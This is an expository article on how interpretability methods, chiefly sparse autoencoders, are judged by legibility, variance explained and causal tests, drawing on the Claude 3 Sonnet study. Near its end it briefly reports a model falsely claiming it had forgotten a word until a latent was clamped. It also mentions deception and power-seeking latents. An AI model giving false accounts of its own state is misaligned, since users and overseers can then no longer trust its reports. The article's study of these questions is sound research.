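# Success criteria for interpretability methods: legible features, variance explained and causal tests

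## Sparse autoencoders and the three criteria

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network works by breaking it into parts that people can understand. Researchers judge the proposed parts by three criteria: whether people can understand them, how much of the network's activity they account for, and whether the network uses each one as its description implies. Most of the work on these criteria concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one.

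### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. If these numbers mean anything, they acquired that meaning as the network learned to predict text during training, and nobody chose it in advance.

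A neuron is a single entry of the vector, in a layer where each entry goes separately through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Although neurons are the obvious units to interpret, many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A reader who knows that this neuron is active still knows very little about what the model is doing.

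One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because when one is present, the activation also looks slightly as if features whose directions overlap with it were present.

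Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions, even though the features then interfere with one another. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

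*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller case to show why rarity matters. Let two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and store both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. This readout fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. It recovers $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% when $p$ is 1%. A linear readout never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are.

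It is harder to establish whether large language models also use superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition as only one hypothesised cause of polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. Their explanation is that a neuron can lower the prediction error more by covering two features ambiguously than by covering one cleanly and ignoring the other.

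### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, then a method for finding them has to look for more directions than the activation has entries. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of values, one for each latent:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector of learned weights and $b_i$ a learned offset. A latent is one learned unit of the SAE, and for any given token most latents should have the value zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the active latents, each in proportion to its value, along with a constant vector $c$:

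$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The full set of latents and their directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared error trains the SAE to reconstruct its input accurately, and the sparsity penalty trains it to do so with few active latents. This form of the penalty assumes that every direction has length one. Without that constraint, an SAE could reduce the penalty by using tiny values and very long directions, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each value by the length of its direction inside the penalty.

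Suppose, for example, that an activation has two entries, $x = (1.8, 2.6)$, and a dictionary has three latents. The latent for French text has the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, the latent for legal language $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and the latent for computer code $(0, -1)$. The encoder weights equal these directions, every offset is $-0.05$, $c$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

The French latent gets the value $0.8 \times 1.8 + 0.6 \times 2.6 - 0.05 = 2.95$ and the legal latent gets 0.95. The code latent gets $-2.65$, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder computes $2.95 \times (0.8, 0.6) + 0.95 \times (-0.6, 0.8) = (1.79, 2.53)$, which is close to the original vector. So the SAE represents this token as strongly French and somewhat legal, although both properties affect both entries of the vector and neither entry alone would reveal them.

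The squared error here is 0.005 and the penalty is $0.1 \times 3.9 = 0.39$, so the loss is 0.395. Values of 3 and 1 would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but the loss would have been 0.400. The penalty thus pulls values below their correct size even when the directions are right. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that several later designs try to remove this effect. A TopK SAE, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest values for each token.

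Real dictionaries are far bigger. Bricken and colleagues focused on one with 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

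### Features and latents

Many papers, including those of Bricken and Templeton, call an SAE's latents "features", though features belong to the network under study. This makes it easy to forget that researchers must show that the two match.

A dictionary's latents can fail to match the model's features in several ways. The researcher picks the number of latents before training, so a dictionary with 34 million latents is no evidence that the model has 34 million features. One feature may also be split across many latents. Shi and colleagues cite a case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in which a two-valued property (the position of a name in a sentence) was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and apparently meaningless set of prompts. Some features may also not be single directions. In several models, the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional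 plane, which a dictionary of separate directions can only cover piece by piece.

### The three criteria

Bricken and colleagues set out what a dictionary needs to be useful for interpreting a network, and the criteria now in use are close to theirs.

Legibility means that a person can understand the units. To test this, someone reads text on which a latent is active, writes a description of the latent, and checks whether the description also holds on other text. Dictionaries are so large that a language model often does this instead. Templeton and colleagues found a latent whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, which makes it about as legible as a latent can be. Its weaker activations included similar bridges and other monuments, so a short label does not fully describe even this latent.

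Coverage is how much of the network's activity the units account for. A dictionary could contain a thousand perfectly clear latents and still leave out most of what the layer does. The usual measure is variance explained, which compares the error of the rebuilt activations with how much the original activations vary. Bricken and colleagues instead measured how much of the layer's functionality the latents preserve, judged by how well the model predicts text.

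The remaining criterion is causal, namely whether the model uses the units as labelled. Researchers test this by changing a latent's value while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. If the Golden Gate Bridge label is right, raising that latent should shift the output towards the bridge rather than an unrelated subject. A standard SAE is trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so a causal test provides evidence that was not used in training. This is why Bricken and colleagues treat downstream effects as a form of validation.

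### Why the evidence is indirect

Researchers can't simply compare the latents with a list of the network's true features, because no such list exists and there is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network has learned that people have not discovered. They leaned towards the third, which counts properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

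Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether their SAE was working, but found none satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues also had no gold standard, so they used the training loss as a rough proxy.

Researchers can get around the problem by generating artificial activations from known directions and checking how many of those directions an SAE finds. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for SAEs, takes this approach. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also used it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance, yet three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the directions. This is strong evidence that an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the right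 directions. It is weaker evidence about any particular language model, since nobody knows how closely real activations resemble the artificial ones. Checks on the metrics themselves have the same limit, because researchers can compute an SAE's true quality only in synthetic models, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes.

For a real network, then, meeting any of the three criteria is indirect evidence, and a method can meet any one while failing the other two.

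Legibility alone is surprisingly easy to achieve. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model from Google. Annotators looked at the sentences that scored highest along a given direction and said whether they saw a pattern. They saw one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of randomly drawn directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions accounts for very little of the activity there, and there is no reason to expect the model to use it the way an annotator describes.

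Perfect coverage is even easier to achieve. Any 512 axes at right angles to each other can reconstruct every activation of a 512-neuron layer exactly. But if the axes are chosen arbitrarily, each one mixes all the neurons, so there is little hope of describing what it responds to, and without a description there is no prediction to test causally. Variance can also mislead in trained dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an SAE assigned 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction. Swapping in that direction's values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token.

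A direction could meet the causal criterion and fail the other two. Suppose an engineer searches for a direction that makes a model answer in French whenever it is added to the activations, and finds one. Its effect is what the label "French" predicts. But on ordinary text, activations might score highly along this direction for many unrelated inputs, and the direction might explain almost none of the variance. Small components with large effects do seem to exist. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) isolated a component that made up only 6–7% of the variance of the vectors standing for various concepts. Swapping this component between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5%. Shi and colleagues, who review the result, found no independent replication of it.

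### Neurons, probes and transcoders

The criteria are not specific to SAEs, though which of them is hard to meet depends on the method.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a named property from activations. They choose the property in advance and don't expect the probe to account for the rest of the activations, so the open causal question is whether the network uses that property. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties can be read linearly even from networks with random weights, which cannot have learned to use them.

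A transcoder is a sparse network like an SAE, but it predicts a sublayer's output from that sublayer's input. It therefore approximates a step of computation, while an SAE only represents a state. For a transcoder, coverage means how well it reproduces the sublayer's output.

Neurons have complete coverage because together they make up the activation, but polysemanticity makes them less legible. They can still be useful units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. When they kept about 200 neurons running normally and held the rest at their average values, the model's preference for the correct verb barely changed. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the sublayer's output instead of the neurons inside it, which made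 the necessary set about 100 times larger. With the inner neurons and a better selection method, the sets were about as small as those made of SAE latents. This causal result covers only one kind of task, and a neuron that contributes to that task could still respond to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean.

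## Deciding what a success would have to show

A researcher who says that an SAE "works" could mean at least four things: one of its latents tracks a concept, the model uses that latent, the dictionary as a whole decomposes the layer, or the method helps with some task. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others, so she needs to decide which she means before measuring anything.

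### Four claims and their evidence

Suppose a researcher finds a latent that seems to respond to French text. To claim that it tracks French, she needs to show that the text is usually French when the latent is active (specificity) and that the latent is usually active when the text is French (sensitivity). A latent can score high on one and low on the other. If it is active on 1,000 tokens of a sample and 900 of them are French, its specificity is 90%. But if the sample contains 10,000 French tokens, its sensitivity is only 9%, and anyone using it to detect French would miss most of it. The claim fails if either measure is low, or if another label, such as "text with accented letters", predicts the latent's activity better. A fair test uses text that was not used to write the label, and includes weak activations as well as strong ones.

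To claim that the model uses the latent, she needs a causal test. Removing the latent on French text should make the model worse at continuing in French, and raising it on English text should push the output towards French. It counts against the claim if the output stays the same, changes in some unrelated way, or changes just as much when she alters a random direction instead. But a null result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that an intervention can have no effect because the model has several redundant circuits for the same behaviour. A positive result holds only for the behaviour and the kind of prompts tested, so an explanation of how a model copies names doesn't automatically explain how it answers factual questions.

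The claim that a dictionary decomposes the layer is about all its latents together. Evidence for it would include an accurate reconstruction from few latents per token, a model that predicts text almost as well from the reconstructions as from the original activations, and a random sample of latents that are legible and have the effects expected from their labels. A handful of impressive latents is not enough, because the researcher may have picked them from millions. The claim is doubtful if the model's predictions depend heavily on the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out, or if the dictionary has no latents for concepts that the model clearly represents. If a second dictionary does equally well with quite different latents, the first is at best one possible decomposition.

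To claim that the method helps with a task, such as finding French emails in an archive, a researcher has to compare it with the best alternative, given the same data and effort. If a simple classifier finds the emails just as well, the claim fails, however legible the latents are. The claim can be true even when the other claims are false, because a latent that the model never uses could still detect French well.

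### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers often make causal claims that their evidence can't support. It uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Its running example is refusal, as when a model declines a harmful request.

At the level of association, researchers only observe. They record a model's activations $h$ on many prompts, along with whether it refused ($y = 1$) or complied ($y = 0$), and find that the activations help to predict refusal:

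$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

Being able to read refusal from a layer's activations does not show that the layer causes the model to refuse. An earlier layer might represent something else, such as violent language, that affects both those activations and the refusal by separate routes.

At the level of intervention, researchers replace the activations with some chosen value $\tilde{h}$, let the rest of the model run, and compare

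$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde{h}))$$

with the usual rate of refusal. The "do" marks a value that someone imposed instead of observing. If the rates differ, then changing these activations changes refusal, on average, over the prompts in the experiment. That doesn't make this layer the only mechanism of refusal, and the effect might disappear on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals).

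A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as whether a model that complied with a particular harmful prompt would have refused if its activations had been $\tilde{h}$. Knowing an intervention's average effect isn't enough to answer this, because an intervention that raises the refusal rate from 20% to 60% leaves many prompts unaffected, and this could be one of them.

Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher level. Two of the most common results about SAEs are accurate reconstruction and descriptions that predict when a latent is active on new text. Both are associational, so neither can show that the model uses a latent.

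Joshi and colleagues add that evidence of the right kind may still fit several answers, which they call a failure of identifiability. Take an autoencoder with encoder $r$ and decoder $q$, trained only to reconstruct its input. For any invertible function $a$ that mixes the latents together, one can build another autoencoder with encoder $a^{-1} \circ r$ and decoder $q \circ a$. Its output is

$$q(a(a^{-1}(r(x)))) = q(r(x)),$$

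exactly the same as before. So the reconstruction error can't reveal whether one latent stands for speech and another for music, or whether both are mixtures of the two. A sparsity penalty excludes many such mixtures, but different sparse dictionaries can still reach similar losses. This is a problem for anyone who claims to have found *the* decomposition of a layer.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to see how common these mismatches are. Roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods supported. That figure depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal, and the annotators acknowledge that some researchers may use them as loose shorthand. The result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

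The line between interventions and counterfactuals is also less sharp for neural networks than for most things scientists study. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical, and so calculate the counterfactual for that edit. The edit is still hard to interpret, because it may change other things the activation represents, and later layers may receive a vector unlike any they normally process. Joshi and colleagues leave open when such an experiment amounts to a true counterfactual. In practice, the most useful parts of their argument are the distinction between observing and intervening and the warning that an intervention's result may have several explanations.

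### When steering works

The warning matters most for steering. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ to the activations makes a model more likely to refuse, and that the effect grows with $\alpha$ in $h + \alpha v$. Joshi and colleagues accept that the vector gives control over refusal, but say this doesn't show that $v$ is how the model encodes refusal.

Suppose an activation has two entries, and the model's tendency to refuse depends only on the first. Adding either $(1, 0)$ or $(1, 5)$ raises that tendency by one unit. The two vectors control refusal equally well, but the second also makes a large change to whatever the other entry represents. Neither experiment shows how the activations vary when the model refuses without steering. Similarly, a steering vector in a real model may combine several concepts, may be one of many that work, or may rely on a shortcut that the model doesn't normally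 use.

The evidence would be better if the same vector also worked on very different prompts, left unrelated behaviour unchanged, and combined predictably with other changes to the model's computation. A vector can produce the desired output and still fail any of these tests.

Some researchers would reply that control is all they need. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen tasks, because measures such as reconstruction and sparsity reveal little about what a model has learned. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one set of prompts is evidence about other prompts only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first set alone. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rewords the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. Their answer seems right for anyone who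 will use a method outside the conditions they tested. For a narrow claim about the tested conditions, the task result is enough. Joshi and colleagues also concede that wide testing can partly make up for not ruling out the other explanations.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

One aim of Templeton and colleagues' May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet was to find out whether SAEs would still work on a much larger model than most earlier work had used. The study is a good example of a composite claim because it reported coverage, legibility and causal effects together.

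All three dictionaries came from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. The same bounds on sparsity and coverage held for all three (fewer than 300 active latents per token, at least 65% of the variance), but the share of dead latents varied widely:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live, approximately |
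|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only a little over four times as many live latents. Templeton and colleagues did not say what values would have counted as failure, and choosing such cutoffs is a separate problem.

For individual latents, they set out to show that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active and that changing the latent changes behaviour in a relevant way.

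*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested specificity on four latents, labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", "brain sciences", "monuments and popular tourist attractions" and "transit infrastructure". Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family as the one studied, rated roughly 1,000 activations of each latent on a scale from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the label cleanly identified the text that activated the latent, a 2 that it was only loosely related to that text or fitted the nearby context, a 1 that the connection was vague or distant, and a 0 that the label was irrelevant to the whole passage. The strongest activations all fitted their labels well, but the scores fell as the activations weakened.

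How much the weak activations matter is disputed. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online in 2024, contends that, by the study's own ratings, a typical activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent has nothing to do with the bridge. It estimates by eye from a graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of activations. The practical worry is that engineers who shut a system down whenever a "code error" latent became active would get many false alarms, but would miss some real errors if they acted only on strong activations.

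Templeton and colleagues had argued that very weak activations are probably not meaningful and that the largest ones affect behaviour most. A commenter on the critique similarly suggested weighting each activation by its size. Both sides' numbers can be right. The evidence supports the label "Golden Gate Bridge" for strong activations of this latent, and a claim about the latent should state that range.

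The study did not measure sensitivity systematically. Templeton and colleagues explained that it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and that a latent may stand for something narrower than its label. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The Golden Gate Bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language they tried. This is encouraging, but these sentences are about as central to the concept as text can be.

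### Clamping and removing latents

To test influence on behaviour, Templeton and colleagues clamped latents, meaning that they fixed a latent at a chosen value for every token while the model ran. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed one latent in the reconstruction, and left the error alone. If the latent's original value is $z_i$, its direction is $d_i$ and the new value is $s$, everything else cancels and the new activation is

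$$x' = x + (s - z_i)\, d_i.$$

Clamping is therefore a form of steering and has the same limits. Because the experiment leaves the error in place, it also doesn't test whether the model could run on the dictionary alone.

Setting the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value made the model begin to identify itself as the bridge. Setting the transit latent to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Interesting results typically required such extreme values, perhaps because related latents normally become active together and the experiment changed only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense. The model would not reach these activations on its own, so the results are weaker evidence about its ordinary computation.

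The most thoroughly tested latent responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, which rules out the simpler label "typos in code". When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set the activation to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the correct code would have produced. Effects in both directions are harder to explain as a general disturbance than an effect in only one.

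They also set latents to zero, which is less artificial because most latents are zero most of the time. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt asked about his team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as one would hope.

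Only three of the ten most active latents on the original prompt were among the ten with the largest effects, and the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activity. So a latent's activity was a poor guide to its importance, at least on this prompt. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the same method revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

### Random samples and chosen examples

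The tests covered very different sets of latents:

| Test | Latents covered | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, active and dead latents | Whole dictionaries | None |
| Ratings by strength of activation | 4 | Chosen for clear meanings |
| Ratings compared with neurons | A sample | Random |
| Predicting activations from a description | 100, and 100 neurons | Random |
| Inspection by hand | 50, and 50 neurons | Random |
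| Clamping | Individual examples | Chosen |
| Setting latents to zero | Those active on a few prompts | Prompts chosen |

In the random samples, latents were more legible than neurons on average, but this does not show that most latents are legible. The study included no clamping test on a random sample, so it gives no estimate of how many latents affect behaviour as their labels predict.

Selection also limits a comparison with simpler steering vectors. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which clamping a latent had already worked and built a simpler vector for each from one or two examples with and without the concept. The simpler vector worked about as well as clamping in two cases and failed in five. Because clamping had worked in all seven, the comparison could not reveal cases where only the simpler vector would work.

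The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had identifiable latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how common it was in the training data. Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably take a dictionary with about a billion live latents. A dictionary can sometimes represent a concept through a combination of latents, since "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

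It is less clear whether different dictionaries find the same features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 latents that the study had listed as safety-relevant in its smallest dictionary, and found related latents for only 7 of them on the list from the largest. But the published lists were probably not exhaustive. One commenter was 80% confident that searching the full dictionary would turn up at least some of the missing matches, so the count is weak evidence of inconsistency.

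### What the study did not claim

Templeton and colleagues regarded steering as compelling evidence that their labels matched how the model used the latents. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, most of the steering examples are not enough to support that conclusion, because they show only that a direction gives control over an output. The code error latent comes closer to meeting the standard, because it responded to a wide range of errors and had opposite effects when set to opposite values.

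Elsewhere they were more cautious, saying that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computations. They also warned against reading much into the existence of latents for deception or power-seeking, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent for dangerous AI might become active because the model is explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. Clamping a latent for hatred and slurs made the model produce racist text, but they did not conclude that it would do so in normal use.

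"Scaling Monosemanticity" did not claim that its method was useful for safety, even though one demonstration pointed that way. When asked to forget a word, the model falsely said that it had. Clamping a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation led the model to reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. This was a single prompt, and the paper concluded only that many of the latents might plausibly be useful.

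## Measuring how much of the model is accounted for

Templeton and colleagues reported that at least 65% of the variance was explained for Claude 3 Sonnet, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing what it is a percentage of. The same is true of scores based on how well the model predicts text. In both cases, easily overlooked choices can change the percentage a great deal.

### Variance explained

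Let $x_t$ be the activation for token $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\bar{x}$ the average activation over the whole sample of text. Then

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

The top of the fraction is the total squared error. The bottom is the error from always guessing the average activation. An SAE that does only as well as this guess scores 0%, a perfect one scores 100%, and one that does worse gets a negative score. Some researchers report the fraction itself, so lower is better. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) do this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* and call the fraction normalised mean squared error.

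Variance explained weights each direction by how much a layer's activations vary along it, regardless of how later layers use that variation. Suppose the activations vary independently along five orthogonal directions, which hold 60%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the variance, and the model's choice between two answers depends only on the direction with 4%. A dictionary that reconstructs the four largest directions perfectly and replaces the smallest with its average explains 96% of the variance but loses everything relevant to the choice, while one that reconstructs only the smallest explains 4% and preserves the choice completely.

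The score also depends on whether the researcher subtracts the average activation. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 9 and the activations vary around it with a total variance of 1. A dictionary that outputs the average every time scores 0% by the formula above. Someone who skipped the subtraction would divide the error of 1 by a total of 10 and report 90%.

Tokens with unusually large activations can dominate variance explained in the same way. If nine tokens lie at a squared distance of 1 from the average and a tenth lies at a squared distance of 100, an SAE that reconstructs only the tenth token explains 100/109 of the variance, or 92%. Scoring each token separately and averaging the scores gives 10%.

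A few entries of the vector can also dominate the score. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that some values in a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If one of 4,096 entries had a standard deviation 64 times that of the others, it would account for half of the total variance, and an SAE that rebuilt only this entry would score 50%.

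Gao and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by subtracting each activation's mean from its entries and then scaling the activation to length one. This gives every token roughly equal weight, although one large entry can still dominate within a token. Their score also doesn't measure errors in an activation's original length, because the scaling removes that length.

The score also depends on the layer, the model and the text. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and found that larger models in the same family needed more latents to reach the same error. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean the same thing on a small model as on a large one. The researchers used passages of only 64 tokens, and acknowledged that these might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. A score from such passages is weak evidence of how well the SAE would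 do on a long document.

### Loss recovered

The other approach is to put the reconstructions into the model in place of the original activations, let the later layers run, and measure the loss. The loss here is the model's average error in predicting the next token. Researchers usually compare it with the loss after an ablation, in which they remove the activations altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

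Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 normally and 2.3 when its activations are replaced with an SAE's reconstructions. The loss is 12.0 if the activations are set to zero (zero ablation) and 5.0 if they are set to their average (mean ablation). With zero ablation as the reference, the SAE recovers $(12.0 - 2.3)/(12.0 - 2.0) = 97\%$ of the loss. With mean ablation, it recovers $(5.0 - 2.3)/(5.0 - 2.0) = 90\%$. The unrecovered share is therefore 3% with one reference and 10% with the other, even though the SAE and the 0.3 increase in loss are the same.

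Zero ablation is an especially generous reference in the residual stream. Setting the whole stream to zero deletes everything the earlier layers have written and gives the later layers a vector unlike any they normally receive. Gao and colleagues point out that the resulting loss is so high that even very poor explanations of the model's behaviour can get high scores. Mean ablation is more demanding because it keeps whatever all tokens have in common. Neither reference is absolutely correct, so it helps if a paper reports the raw losses. With all four numbers in the example, a reader can work out either percentage.

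The raw losses also give a better sense of the damage. Although the SAE scores 97%, it raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.3. The geometric mean probability that the model gives the correct token therefore falls noticeably, from about 13.5% to about 10%.

Average loss can hide changes that cancel out. If running the model on reconstructions lowers the probability of the correct token from 80% to 40% in one sentence and raises it from 40% to 80% in another, the average loss is unchanged even though the model's predictions changed in both. Researchers therefore sometimes use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares all of the model's predicted probabilities at each token, with and without the reconstructions.

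Gao and colleagues found that variance explained predicts the loss within one SAE design. When they held the number of active latents fixed and varied only the dictionary size, the extra loss followed a power law in the reconstruction error. But this relationship differed between designs. On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs increased the model's loss less than other designs with the same reconstruction error. A researcher who compares two designs therefore has to measure the loss directly.

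### Damage as lost training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no ablation. They asked how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model that predicts text as well as the model with the SAE inserted. Researchers can estimate this by plotting loss against compute for several similar models and finding where the curve matches the loss with the SAE inserted. In the example above, if a similar model trained with a tenth of the original model's compute also has a loss of 2.3, then inserting the SAE is equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute.

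Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look much worse when the loss they add is converted into training compute. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that its largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zero ablation. With the same SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The two figures differ so much because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so the last small improvements take a great deal of compute, and the SAE's reconstruction loses those improvements.

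Few people outside the company that trained a model could calculate this compute figure, since it requires a family of comparable models. It also reflects only average loss. A large model running on imperfect reconstructions may have different strengths and weaknesses from a small model with the same loss. For example, it might keep obscure knowledge that the small model never learned but fail at something the small model does easily. Still, the compute figure is a useful corrective to a score of 98%, which most readers would take to mean that almost nothing is missing.

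### Sparsity and the frontier

Variance explained and loss recovered mean little without L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Enough arbitrary axes can reconstruct any activation, so accurate reconstruction counts as a success only when few latents are active.

A dictionary with few active latents per token can still reconstruct activations perfectly without revealing any structure if its size is unlimited. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token, which could have a separate latent for every possible activation. A fair comparison therefore has to hold both the L0 and the total number of latents fixed.

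They fitted a formula for the normalised error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ the number active on each token:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The other term doesn't depend on $n$, so it is the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the formula gives these values:

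| Active latents per token | Variance explained | Limit for an infinitely large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 58% | 80% |
| 128 | 66% | 82% |
| 512 | 73% | 84% |

Someone who reported only the middle column could raise the score from 58% to 73% by changing one setting. Allowing 128 active latents gives 66%, and matching that with 32 would require a dictionary about 19 times larger. The formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the length of the activation, and the limits in the last column are extrapolations.

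A sparsity–reconstruction frontier plots this trade-off, with L0 on the horizontal axis and error (or extra loss) on the vertical axis. Researchers train one SAE design at several levels of sparsity and join the points into a curve. Lower and further left is better. To compare two designs, one can pick an L0 and read off the two errors, or pick an error and read off how many active latents each design needs. A design whose curve is lower throughout reconstructs better at every sparsity tested, but if the curves cross, the better design depends on the L0 one intends to use. With 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs had a better curve than standard ReLU SAEs and one about as good as that of another design, Gated SAEs.

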